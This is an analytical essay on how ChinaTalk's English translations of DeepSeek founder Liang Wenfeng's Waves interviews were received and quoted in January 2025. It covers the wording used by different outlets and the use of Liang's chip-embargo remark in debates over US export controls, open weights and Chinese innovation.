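# The Reception of ChinaTalk's DeepSeek Translations by Irene Zhang and Colleagues, January 2025

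## The interviews, their translators and how they reached Western readers

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023. Its money came from High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015. Liang rarely talks to journalists, and at the start of 2025 almost everything the public knew of his views on AI came from two long interviews with Waves (暗涌), a sub-brand of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. The reporter Yu Lili conducted both, and Waves published them in May 2023 and July 2024. ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast on China and technology, translated them into English in late 2024, a few weeks before they drew wide interest.

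### The market shock of January 2025

DeepSeek released the language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers, on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, as WIRED reported in *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. Investors reacted a week later, on Monday 27 January, when shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% and the Nasdaq index fell 3%, according to Ma (2025) in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, though its shares rose about 9% the next day, as Mok recounts in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

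DeepSeek's claim that training V3 cost $5.576 million alarmed investors. According to Mok, the figure comes from running 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said the figure excluded its earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because it is based on a rental price, it also leaves out what the company paid to buy and house its chips. The figure applies to V3, but on 29 January Lazarus (2025), in *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*, attached it to DeepSeek's "latest model", which by then was R1. Mok knew of no substantive evidence against the number, but called it a unilateral assertion that DeepSeek had framed to look as economical as possible.

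Liang could have said whether DeepSeek had spent more than it admitted, or had got round the American export controls that have limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but he was not talking. DeepSeek did not respond to WIRED or, at first, to Ma. Yam and Ha (2025), in *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing*, reported for Radio Free Asia that Liang had just given Premier Li Qiang his opinions on a draft government report, but they had no quotes from him at the meeting. The newsletter Pekingnology, in *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*, wrote that neither the foreign press nor China's own state media could get access to the company. It counted "perhaps only two first-person accounts" from DeepSeek, the Waves interviews, so it translated an old interview with someone else at High-Flyer. Kurtenbach (2025), in *Upstart Chinese AI company DeepSeek's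 founder*, asked DeepSeek's chatbot about Liang. It first named a different entrepreneur whose name is spelled the same in roman letters, then replied that no public information about Liang's background existed.

So the two Waves interviews had to stand in for a press office.

### Who translated what

ChinaTalk published the 2024 interview on 27 November 2024 and the 2023 one on 9 December. The archive page ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* lists five names for the 2024 interview: Jordan Schneider, Angela Shen, Irene Zhang, Yiwen and Nicholas Welch. Lily Ottinger has the sole byline on the 2023 interview. The five-name byline doesn't show who translated which passage, or who translated and who edited, and no known source credits the Liang translation to Zhang alone. Calling it "Zhang's translation" leaves out the other four people named.

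Zhang studied history and English at Oxford and became an editor at ChinaTalk, according to *Irene Zhang*, a short biography from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (APF Canada), where Zhang had been a research scholar. Zhang had presented Chinese technology executives to English readers before. *What Huawei's CEO Thinks of America* (Zhang, 2023), which has a single byline, introduced translated excerpts from a speech by Ren Zhengfei. In the week of the crash, Zhang also shared the byline on *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose main item was a translation of notes from a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek among Chinese researchers and investors.

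ChinaTalk's translation of the Liang interview dates from November, before the crash and the full release of R1. In their introduction, the team praises DeepSeek's "latest R1 model" and clarifies three paragraphs later that they mean R1-Lite-Preview, an early version. A reader who arrived in late January would naturally have taken the phrase to mean the model in the headlines.

### What "annotated" means

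*Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's "annotated translation" of the 2024 interview, opens with an introduction that is not part of Waves' text and includes claims Liang never made. One is a guess that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. That figure comes from the chip analyst Dylan Patel, even when it is cited to the interview. The introduction describes the 50,000 chips as "orders of magnitude" more computing power than the 10,000 older A100s the company acknowledged. That is an overstatement, because 50,000 is only five times 10,000 and Hopper chips are not fast enough to make up the difference. Participants in the closed-door discussion that Schneider and colleagues translated in January flatly rejected the 50,000 figure and put the stock at 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s.

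The translators' notes and links are mostly helpful. They print the Chinese beside many of the striking phrases (OpenAI is not a god, OpenAI不是神) and link to the original on WeChat, so that a reader of Chinese can check them. Their explanations are sometimes guesses. Yu tells Liang that people are calling DeepSeek the industry's catfish because its low prices set off a price war, and Liang replies that it became a catfish by accident. A translator's note traces this, with a "likely", to Wong Kar-wai's television series *Blossoms Shanghai*. A plainer explanation is the catfish effect, a common management idea that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps the sardines moving. Cosmia Nebula, who translated both interviews for the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, in a document that opens with Yu (2023), *The Madness of High-Flyer*, renders the word as "the proverbial catfish" and links it to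 the Chinese encyclopedia entry on the effect. The note doesn't affect the argument about DeepSeek, but it shows that the annotations are opinions and can be wrong.

Schneider's comments pose a different risk because of their placement. Liang describes how a young researcher thought of multi-head latent attention, a design that cuts the memory a model needs. A bracketed comment follows in the same paragraph, opening with "Jordan:" and running longer than Liang's answer. Schneider compares the episode with Alec Radford's early work on OpenAI's GPT models and argues that progress in algorithms, unlike progress in chip manufacturing, is open to any "sharp and hungry 20something (of which China has many!)". This is ChinaTalk's own thesis about Chinese talent. The brackets mark the comment as Schneider's, but they are easy to lose when somebody copies the paragraph into a post.

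### Rival English versions

ChinaTalk's translations were among several available in English. Besides Nebula's, there was one from the China Academy, which Ma used, and another on MR Online, which renders "catfish" as "disruptor" and so loses the idiom. CGTN (2025), the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster, published excerpts from both interviews in Chinese with its own English translation underneath.

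The versions mostly agree on substance. One exception follows Liang's remark that Chinese companies have grown used to letting others innovate while they make money from applications. In ChinaTalk's text he adds that "this isn't inevitable", and in Nebula's that it is not something to take for granted. In the China Academy's text, as Ma quotes it, he says that "this isn't sustainable", which turns a remark about habit into a forecast.

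Nebula sometimes edited more carefully than ChinaTalk. Waves had quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in Chinese. ChinaTalk translated the Chinese back into English, and its version has Clark saying that DeepSeek hired "unfathomable geniuses" in the preamble and "inscrutable wizards" further down. Nebula's edition of Yu takes Clark's original words, "inscrutable wizards", from his newsletter and uses them both times. Nebula also translates a phrase of the writer Lu Xun's as "yoinkism" and explains the joke, while ChinaTalk uses the duller but probably safer "indiscriminate borrowing".

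Some readers got Liang's words even less directly. The Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily took its account from CGTN and then published it in English as *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China*. "Fare evasion" is almost certainly a mistranslation, by way of Korean, of Liang's remark that China should stop freeriding on Western technology.

### How journalists quoted Liang

Some of the journalists and analysts who quoted Liang that winter named or linked to ChinaTalk, some printed its English translation without credit, and others worked from the Chinese or from another translation. Those who named ChinaTalk often did not quote its translation.

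Pekingnology names ChinaTalk and points readers to both translations. *Deepseek is More Wall Street Than Silicon Valley*, a Culpium newsletter essay from Taipei, judges that nobody had done a better job than Schneider's team of collating and translating material on Liang, but its quotations from Liang are worded differently from ChinaTalk's. Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, cites ChinaTalk for a claim that DeepSeek works at a fourfold disadvantage in computing power, but also quotes Liang at length in wording that differs from ChinaTalk's.

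Kurtenbach's profile for the Associated Press is the clear case of a story using ChinaTalk's English wording without credit. It attributes the quotations to Waves. A single wire story matters a good deal because newspapers in many countries reprint it.

It is less clear whether a New York Times profile of Liang used ChinaTalk's translation. The syndicated copy, The Star's *Who is the founder of the AI startup DeepSeek?* (2025), credits only 36Kr. It quotes Liang as saying that everyone at DeepSeek has "their own unique journey" and that the price cut was "just something we did along the way". Both phrases appear in ChinaTalk, and neither is the obvious rendering; Nebula has "growth experience" and "a side effect". But the surrounding sentences differ slightly from ChinaTalk's, and Culpium reports that Paul Mozur of the Times, who is fluent in Chinese, drew on the 36Kr interviews for a profile.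 The text is consistent with a reporter translating from the Chinese while consulting ChinaTalk's version, but a reporter who never saw ChinaTalk might also have produced it. By 31 January, four days after the crash, Fortune had printed the "unique journey" sentence exactly as the Times had it, in Burleigh's *DeepSeek's CEO came out of nowhere to challenge Jensen Huang* (2025).

The remaining pieces quoted Liang in English that did not come from ChinaTalk. Of the two other Fortune pieces, Ma's credits the China Academy and Lazarus's credits Waves and 36Kr, with wording that differs from ChinaTalk's. WIRED credits 36Kr and quotes Liang as promising recruits "the hardest questions in the world", where ChinaTalk has "the world's toughest challenges"; its writer probably translated directly from the Chinese. Yam and Ha, writing for Radio Free Asia's Cantonese service, took Liang's words from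 The Paper, a state-backed Chinese outlet, and the service's own translator put their article into English. Sun (2025), in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want*, an opinion piece for the Australian site Crikey, quotes Liang as saying that giving work away is "an additional honour", where ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that contributing "earns us respect".

On this evidence, large outlets used ChinaTalk's wording much less than its reputation as the source for Liang would suggest. Several of them had staff who could read the Chinese original, which was easily available online.

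### What matching words can show

The case for the Associated Press rests on wording. Liang is explaining why DeepSeek does original research instead of copying American models. On 29 January the Indian newspaper Telangana Today ran his answer in AP's *When DeepSeek was asked who Liang Wenfeng is* (2025) and put part of it under the headline. The Manila Bulletin carried the same story that day under Kurtenbach's byline. The opening of the answer exists in at least four English versions.

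| Version | Liang's words |
|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | "Chinese AI can't be in the position of following forever" |
| Kurtenbach | identical to ChinaTalk |
| Nebula's edition of Yu | "Chinese AI can't stay a follower forever" |
| CGTN | "China's AI cannot remain in a follower position forever" |
| Mok | "China's AI technology won't keep following in the footsteps of its predecessors forever" |

Kurtenbach's quotation goes on for two more sentences and agrees with ChinaTalk for all 62 words, down to the dash. That looks conclusive, but much of the agreement is worth less than it seems. The middle sentence, in which Liang says the real gap with America is between originality and imitation, is the same in Nebula's translation except that Nebula writes "US" for "United States". The Chinese is simple, and Liang used the English word "gap" himself, as the original text that CGTN prints makes plain.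 Two people who translate it literally will land in the same place. The same goes for Kurtenbach's line that Liang spends his days "reading papers, writing code, and participating in group discussions". ChinaTalk and Nebula both have those exact words. (They come from Yu's introduction to the interview, incidentally, and Kurtenbach reports them as something Liang said.)

The wording in Kurtenbach's wire story very likely originated with ChinaTalk. The phrase "in the position of following" is stiff English that keeps close to the Chinese word order, and Nebula and CGTN each smoothed it differently. "Some exploration is inescapable" doesn't appear in Nebula's version either. Kurtenbach also dates the interview to November, when ChinaTalk posted it, rather than to when Waves did.

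They do not establish that Kurtenbach read ChinaTalk, because the passage could have come from a social media post or another article that had already dropped the credit. Different wording doesn't rule out use of the translations either, since Culpium's writer had plainly read them and still quoted Liang in other words. Five people signed the text, and the wording doesn't show which of them chose "the position of following".

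## The chip-ban sentence in the argument over export controls

Liang made his best-known remark about American chip policy while answering a question about fundraising. Yu asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, mentioning press reports that High-Flyer would spin the company off and list it, and suggesting that AI start-ups in Silicon Valley always end up tied to bigger firms. Liang replied that DeepSeek had no short-term financing plans. In ChinaTalk's translation, he continued, "Money has never been the problem for us ..."

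Six months later, after the market shock, analysts in Washington were quoting this as testimony on whether the export controls worked.

### What Liang said and what people heard

The Chinese text from 暗涌 (Waves) reads 我们面临的问题从来不是钱,而是高端芯片被禁运, which literally says that the problem DeepSeek faces has never been money, but the embargo on high-end chips. Nebula's edition of Yu stays close to this wording. The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025) has "Our challenge has never been money; it's the embargo on high-end chips." ChinaTalk uses "the problem" twice where the Chinese uses it once, which makes the ban sound slightly more like DeepSeek's only trouble. Otherwise the versions agree, and the policy argument doesn't depend on which one a reader used.

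The paraphrases, however, go beyond what Liang said here. He compared chips with money because Yu had asked about money, and he did not rank chips against talent, data or technique. The retellings called the ban DeepSeek's "primary bottleneck", "primary obstacle", "primary constraint" and "main challenge". Liang may well have believed all of those.

He was also speaking in July 2024, nine months after the United States had tightened its chip rules and before DeepSeek released V3 or R1. However much the ban was hindering DeepSeek that summer, the company still built the two models that people were arguing about in January.

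### The case for keeping the controls

Defenders of the controls used the remark in an argument that none of them set out in full. It goes roughly like this. Liang runs DeepSeek, so he would know what holds it back, and he says it is a shortage of chips. DeepSeek is at the front of Chinese AI, so the same shortage holds back China's best work generally. The controls are therefore working, and the United States should keep them.

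Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years running its policy research and preparedness teams, came closest to making the whole argument. In *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, a transcript published on 25 January (Schneider, 2025), he complained about an op-ed that took DeepSeek's small computing budget as proof that export controls don't matter. In reply, he quoted Liang's remark in ChinaTalk's exact words and told Schneider that it came from "an interview you translated". Nobody else in this debate used and credited ChinaTalk's English so clearly.

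Brundage then argued that if having fewer chips were better, it would make sense to take chips away from American companies. No one would propose that, he said, because every lab would rather have more. DeepSeek would not choose to work with half or a tenth of its current chips, and it would happily buy 100,000 more if Washington relaxed the rules.

This refutes the idea that DeepSeek was better off for being short of chips. It is less effective against the milder claim that the shortage made DeepSeek look for efficient methods it would otherwise have found later. Brundage largely granted that claim, telling Schneider that the controls had made DeepSeek's efficiency "more likely", but he argued that a policy can have a bad side effect and still do more good than harm: "imperfect is not the same as counterproductive." Chips also matter after training. Even if someone compressed the best possible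 model to the smallest possible size, a country would want to run thousands of copies at once, which would require hardware.

Three days later, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) answered questions about DeepSeek for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*. Sam Winter-Levy cited the company's CEO as having "explicitly said" that access to computing power was its primary obstacle, but did not name a translation. Winter-Levy thought it now looked doubtful that export controls would prevent China from training any highly capable model. DeepSeek's success did not, in Winter-Levy's view, weaken the more modest hope that the controls would slow the spread of powerful AI through China's economy and military, since building one impressive model takes far less computing power than serving billions of people.

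ChinaTalk also ran a guest post by Lennart Heim, who studies computing power at the think tank RAND, and Sihao Huang. The post quotes Liang but doesn't use ChinaTalk's translation; its version begins "Our problem has never been funding". Heim and Huang argue that real restrictions on AI chips started only in October 2023, when the United States closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell China the H800, a chip designed to stay within the original limits. In their view, the controls had not yet had time to constrain Chinese labs, which were still using hardware from before the ban because data centres last for years. The controls would be tested when the labs had to replace that hardware.

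Heim and Huang support this with a second quotation, but they misread Liang when they present him as acknowledging "a 4x compute disadvantage". In the interview, he is explaining why Chinese models lag. He estimates that the best Chinese labs need twice the computing power for the same result because their model designs and training methods are weaker, and double that again because they get less out of their data. The estimate describes how inefficiently Chinese labs used computing power, not how many chips they could buy. Mok's fourfold disadvantage probably comes from the same passage. Inefficiency does make a chip shortage more damaging, but better methods can fix it without more chips, and Liang said that DeepSeek was working on this.

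Heim and Ashley Lin returned to the remark on 5 February in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They wrote that by Liang's own account the embargo "remains" the company's primary constraint. Liang had made the comment nearly seven months earlier, before DeepSeek trained the models under discussion, so it is weak support for "remains".

Generalizing from DeepSeek to Chinese AI companies as a whole is less justified than any of these writers acknowledged. DeepSeek had a hedge fund's backing. In the same interview, Liang says China's six other large-model start-ups are still burning money and expects only two or three to survive, so money was plainly a problem for them. When Yu asks what Chinese companies in general lack for innovation, he answers that they lack confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people. He does not mention chips. The technology investor Kevin Xu, interviewed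 by ChinaTalk, called DeepSeek a "unique example" and advised most people to pause before generalizing from it. The argument is stronger for large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which had plenty of money and faced the same ban, but in their case it no longer relies on Liang's statement.

### Scarcity as a spur

Others concluded from the same shortage that the controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published on 29 January, makes this case most fully. It argues that American labs with nearly unlimited computing power feel little pressure to use it well, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not get huge numbers of the best chips, so they focused on training models efficiently. It adds that other Chinese companies under the same restrictions were surely doing the same. On this view, China will have both the hardware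 and the efficient methods when it eventually makes its own leading chips, and American chipmakers lose sales in the meantime.

The Brookings commentary relies on DeepSeek's claims about its training costs and says the conclusion follows if those claims prove accurate. It does not quote Liang, which is a little surprising because its argument depends on DeepSeek having been short of chips, and Liang is the best source on that.

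*DeepSeek: How China's 'AI heroes' overcame US curbs to stun Silicon Valley* (2025), a BBC News report, comes nearest to connecting Liang's words with this view. Wang and da Silva report that Liang described the chip ban as the company's "main challenge". A few paragraphs later they quote Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who says the restrictions "forced Chinese companies like DeepSeek to innovate". The reporters, not Zhang, put the two remarks together. Zhang also grants that the restrictions pose challenges, and she does not call for lifting them. Named defenders of the controls therefore used Liang's remark, but no one who thought the controls had failed used it as clearly.

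Lin and Heim's RAND piece has the best replies to the backfire argument. Efficiency was improving anyway, since better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months over the previous twelve years, a 262,000-fold reduction in all. Labs with plenty of chips also build small, cheap models. And if scarcity produced better research, poor start-ups would lead the field, but the leaders had each spent more than $500 million on chips. Like Brundage's test, this last point shows only that chips help on balance, which a sensible critic of the controls can accept.

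### A limit can bind without stopping anyone

Both camps can accept Liang's remark, since a chip shortage can badly hurt a company and still leave it able to catch its rivals. Hypothetical figures in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, illustrate this. He supposes that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, one costing $10 million solves 40%, and one costing $100 million solves 60%.

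Now suppose a ban limits one lab to $10 million of computing while a rival spends $100 million. The restricted lab discovers a method that gets ten times as much out of each chip, and it reaches 60%, level with the rival. The ban is still holding the lab back, even though onlookers announce that it has failed, because with the new method and $100 million the lab would reach about 80%, if the pattern continues. Its founder can therefore truthfully complain about chips even when the lab has caught up. And if the lab publishes its method, as DeepSeek does, the rival can adopt it and move ahead again. Heim and Huang make this last point without the numbers, arguing that the same gain in efficiency lets a small lab match today's models and lets a large one build better models.

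The two camps disagree about whether the lab would have found the method without the ban. Liang's remark doesn't address that question, but other parts of the interview do, and they support different answers. When Yu asks why DeepSeek redesigned its models instead of copying Meta's Llama, as most Chinese companies did, Liang says that the company is aiming at artificial general intelligence and wants stronger models "with limited resources". This suggests that scarcity played a part. But when Yu asks where multi-head latent attention came from, Liang credits a young researcher's idea and doesn't mention chips. In the same Carnegie piece in which Winter-Levy cites Liang for the other side, Matt Sheehan says the efficiency was "likely a knock-on effect" of the controls. That seems a reasonable guess, though the evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim.

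### Amodei's defence

Amodei's essay, published in the days after the crash, defends the controls as strongly as Brundage does but rejects what Brundage infers from Liang's comments. Amodei writes that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies" and that the controls were not the main cause of its innovations, which he credits to talented engineers. He had evidently seen interviews with DeepSeek's people, since he remarks that they seem like curious researchers who want to make useful technology, but he doesn't mention Liang's complaint about chips.

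Amodei guesses that AI costs fall about fourfold a year, and DeepSeek's V3 was roughly where that trend predicted. Companies spend the savings on better models. He expects AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argues that only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting millions of chips. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion. On this view, DeepSeek's success is not evidence against the controls, because they weren't meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China.

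Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei says he is leaving that contest aside. His argument has an advantage over the one built on Liang's remark, because more good models from DeepSeek would not undermine it. But it depends on a forecast. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim, in the same essay, that DeepSeek's mixed collection of chips shows the controls "actually working", because the collection proves little either way if the controls were never meant to operate at that scale.

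People who favour export controls cannot comfortably use both defences, because Brundage's assumes that DeepSeek was already short of chips and Amodei's assumes that it had nearly enough. Brundage told Schneider that a lack of chips forced DeepSeek to be efficient, while Amodei says that it mostly didn't. Every lab wants more chips, and Liang himself said in the 2023 interview that for researchers, in Nebula's translation of Yu, "the thirst for compute is never-ending." But an American lab stops buying when its money runs out, while DeepSeek had money and could not legally spend it on the best chips. This difference means that Liang didn't contradict himself, but it doesn't reconcile Brundage with Amodei.

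### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

Much of that disagreement arose because nobody outside DeepSeek knew how many chips it had. The A100s the company acknowledged having were from before the ban. Patel's guess of 50,000 was for Hopper chips, a family of Nvidia processors that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, but as the figure spread, people applied it to one specific model or another.

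| Source | DeepSeek's chips |
|---|---|
| Waves, in ChinaTalk's translation | 10,000 A100s |
| Patel, in ChinaTalk's introduction | more than 50,000 Hopper chips |
| Amodei, in early interviews | 50,000 H100s |
| Amodei, corrected in a footnote | 50,000 in all, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s |
| Heim and Huang | 10,000 A100s and, reportedly, 50,000 H800s |
| Wang and da Silva, citing MIT Technology Review | 10,000 to 50,000 A100s |

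Amodei called his "50,000 H100's" a "subtly incorrect summary of the reporting" and thought the correction didn't change the situation much. He may be right about DeepSeek's overall strength, but the correction matters a good deal for judging the controls. The United States has never allowed sales of the H100 to China, so 50,000 of them would mean large-scale smuggling. The H800 was legal until October 2023, so a large stock of those would mean that the government wrote a weak rule and took a year to fix it. The H20 was still legal when Amodei wrote. Lin and Heim put its computing performance at 6.7 times worse than the H100's, though it runs finished models well.

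The table also makes the figure look better supported than it is. Amodei took his breakdown from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, so he and ChinaTalk's introduction were relying on the same source. He acknowledged the weakness in an interview published on 5 February, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025). He told ChinaTalk that about 10,000 of the chips were supposedly H100s, but that "none of this is confirmed" and DeepSeek had not given the numbers itself. The participants in the closed-door discussion that ChinaTalk translated that winter put the number of chips far lower.

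If they were right, DeepSeek had perhaps a quarter of the chips Amodei supposed, mostly older ones, and he was wrong to claim that it was hardly more constrained than its American rivals. Brundage would then have read Liang's complaint correctly. If Patel was right, DeepSeek had between a third and a half as many chips as a leading American lab, by Amodei's estimate, and the complaint sounds more like a research company's ordinary wish for more chips. The American side of the comparison is also uncertain, since Lin and Heim credit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips each.

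### From analysts to lawmakers

Liang's words reached Washington mainly through think tanks. RAND republished Lin and Heim's commentary from The Wire China's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), where it ran beside an image of a letter from John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the chairman and ranking member of the House Select Committee on China. Legislators and analysts were clearly working on the same question at the same time, but the image is not evidence that the two congressmen had read Liang.

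In his *Written Testimony* to the House science committee that April, Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), said it was unfair to compare DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms spend. He also explained that the 2022 rules restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a degraded version of the H100. Heim, Huang and Amodei rely on the same history, which supports the case for better-drafted controls whether or not one cites Liang. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* does quote Liang, from the 2023 interview. No member of Congress or committee report has been shown to use the chip-ban sentence in ChinaTalk's wording, and it would be a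 mistake to credit the translation with changing policy.

U.S. policy tightened and then loosened. Amodei, Heim and Huang had all wanted the United States to address the H20. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025, reversed itself that summer, and in December agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared that decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A year earlier, he had treated any H100 in DeepSeek's possession as a sign of smuggling. The controls still limited Chinese access to Nvidia's most advanced chips in July 2026, according to Zhang Yushuo's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Zhang also reports that Liang told investors resources were the biggest gap between DeepSeek and the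 Americans.

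## What readers concluded about open weights and Chinese innovation

People also cited Liang's firm views on two questions that had little to do with chip policy: whether DeepSeek would keep giving its models away, and whether Chinese companies could invent things, not just copy them.

### Liang's reasons for openness

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run them. It also releases technical reports and code, with a licence that lets others change the code and sell what they make from it. It keeps its training data to itself, as ChinaTalk noted in *DeepSeek: A Tragedy Foretold?*

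In the 2024 interview, Yu asks Liang what stops rivals from copying inventions that DeepSeek pays for and then publishes. Liang answers, in ChinaTalk's translation, that secrecy gives only a "temporary" moat against a disruptive technology, and that OpenAI's secrecy has not kept others from catching up. He says DeepSeek's protection lies in its staff and the know-how they build together. The company loses nothing by publishing, he says, and engineers enjoy seeing others follow their work. He calls open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and says that contributing earns DeepSeek respect.

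Later Yu points out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral both started with open models and then moved to closed ones, and asks whether DeepSeek will do the same. "We will not change to closed source," Liang replies. He thinks it is more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first.

The promise is firmer than the reasons for it. A temporary moat can still be very profitable, and Liang makes a similar point about Nvidia, saying that its chips contain no real secrets but take so long to copy that its moat "remains quite wide". Publishing costs a company nothing only if it isn't trying to earn much from its models, and DeepSeek didn't need to because High-Flyer funded it.

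The more practical reason for open weights is the ecosystem. Liang wanted other companies to build products on DeepSeek's models, and he thought Chinese chipmakers struggled partly because they had no technical community around them and got their information second-hand. Closing the models would make it harder to build those products and to form such a community. But Liang said only that the ecosystem comes first, and Yu didn't ask what comes after.

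Translation affected how political Liang Wenfeng's remark about sharing work sounded. A Reuters profile of 28 January, which Fidelity carried as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, quotes him as saying that a company which shares its work "will have soft power". ChinaTalk translates the phrase as "a cultural attraction". "Soft power" is a foreign policy term, and it makes a remark about why engineers like working at DeepSeek sound like one about China's influence abroad.

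### Would it last?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, passed Liang's reasons on to a wide audience. His *DeepSeek FAQ* of 27 January attributed the company's openness to its need for talent and to the idea of open source as "cultural behavior", ChinaTalk's phrase. Thompson also expected AI models to become commodities. If he was right, secrecy would protect little, and Liang's policy would make business sense as well as being idealistic. Thompson's colleague Andrew Sharp recommended the FAQ to readers who were getting confused texts from relatives. He also summarised Thompson's objection to calling DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment", which was that the Soviets, unlike DeepSeek, did not explain in detail how they had done it.

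Miles Brundage was less trusting of DeepSeek's commitment to open source. In the conversation with Schneider where he defended export controls, he said the commitment was explicit and long-term, with fewer caveats than Meta's, but added, "I don't actually believe it will continue." He expected both DeepSeek's employees and the Chinese government to start questioning the policy as the models grew more capable. He also doubted that releasing everything forever would be good for the world.

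Schneider agreed, mainly because of how he thought Beijing would react. The Chinese government had tolerated and even encouraged other open technology, such as the RISC-V chip-design standard, but nobody can use a chip standard to cause unrest. China's rules for releasing AI models focused on their output about subjects like Tiananmen and Xinjiang. Schneider said a model could pass those tests and still help someone cut off a city's power. He thought no government would accept that, and Liang's meeting with the premier meant that officials were now paying attention.

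*A Tragedy Foretold?* also raised the problem of money. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and makes money from the cloud services around them. Meta can give models away because cheap AI makes its other products more valuable. DeepSeek had no other product and no near-term plan for profit, and Liang had said in the 2023 interview that his research had no commercial rationale. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, called open source "a kind of IQ tax" because he thought it made so little sense for customers. The article nonetheless accepted DeepSeek's idealism as sincere because the company behaved nothing like a state-backed one, though it acknowledged that Chinese policy had favoured open-source software for years to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

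In a note added to the article, Schneider pointed to Liang's admission that a lack of chips was holding him back. Schneider thought that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, which had far more chips, would soon approach Liang, and that he might not refuse them. OpenAI had made a similar bargain with Microsoft. Defenders of export controls had quoted Liang's sentence about the chip ban as evidence of DeepSeek's weakness, but it was also a reason to doubt that DeepSeek would remain as it was.

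These doubters didn't accuse Liang of lying, but questioned whether he would get to decide if DeepSeek's models stayed open, and whether he would decide the same way once his circumstances changed. An interview from July 2024 is poor evidence on either point. DeepSeek kept releasing open models for longer than Brundage's remark might suggest, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was still doing so in April 2026, when V4 came out. But Brundage and Schneider had tied their forecasts to models becoming more dangerous rather than to a date.

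Kevin Xu, a former GitHub employee, later gave a less flattering explanation for openness in Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*. He describes it as a well-tried way for companies that are behind to catch up and erode the leader's advantage. Meta did this with Llama, and most Chinese labs admitted they were behind when ChatGPT appeared. Xu thinks openness has since become a habit in China because academics publish by default and move easily between universities and companies. Liang was determined that DeepSeek should stop following, but if catching up is the main motive for openness, a company that takes the lead has less reason to stay open.

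### Originality and imitation

Yu asks Liang what bigger thing he is betting on, since technical leads in AI rarely last. Liang replies that the real gap between China and the United States is one of originality versus imitation, rather than the one or two years people talk about. He traces this gap to the habits of Chinese companies. He says they lay at home for thirty years waiting for better hardware to fall out of the sky every 18 months, and that they now treat progress in AI the same way.

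Many readers took this as a description of what DeepSeek had already achieved. MR Online introduced its translation with talk of an "Eastern-led revolution". Mok was more careful, but thought DeepSeek's success might signal a new wave of indigenous innovation under a joint "private-public" banner, and quoted Liang on China's need for people at the frontier. (Mok also thought it unlikely that the state had planned DeepSeek's rise, which leaves the public half of the banner looking thin.)

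Liang was more modest. When Yu asked why V2 had surprised Silicon Valley, Liang called the work "quite ordinary" compared with what Americans produce every day. He said they were surprised because a Chinese company had done it.

V2 is nevertheless fairly good evidence for Liang's case. Multi-head latent attention changed a part of the model that few people had managed to improve, and Waves reported that it cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. R1, the model that led readers to the interview, was less original and is weaker evidence. Brundage said that OpenAI's o1 had inspired it. DeepSeek worked out for itself how to train such a model and published the method, which OpenAI had not done, but OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible.

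Liang also tentatively estimated that China's best labs were behind by a factor of four in mid-2024, multiplying a twofold gap in model design and training by a twofold gap in data efficiency. Heim and Huang misread this estimate as describing a shortage of chips at DeepSeek.

Suppose a leading foreign lab uses 100 units of computing power on a model. A Chinese lab with a weaker design needs 200, or four times the original amount, 400, if it also needs twice the data. This calculation assumes the two weaknesses are independent, and Liang didn't say how he had estimated either.

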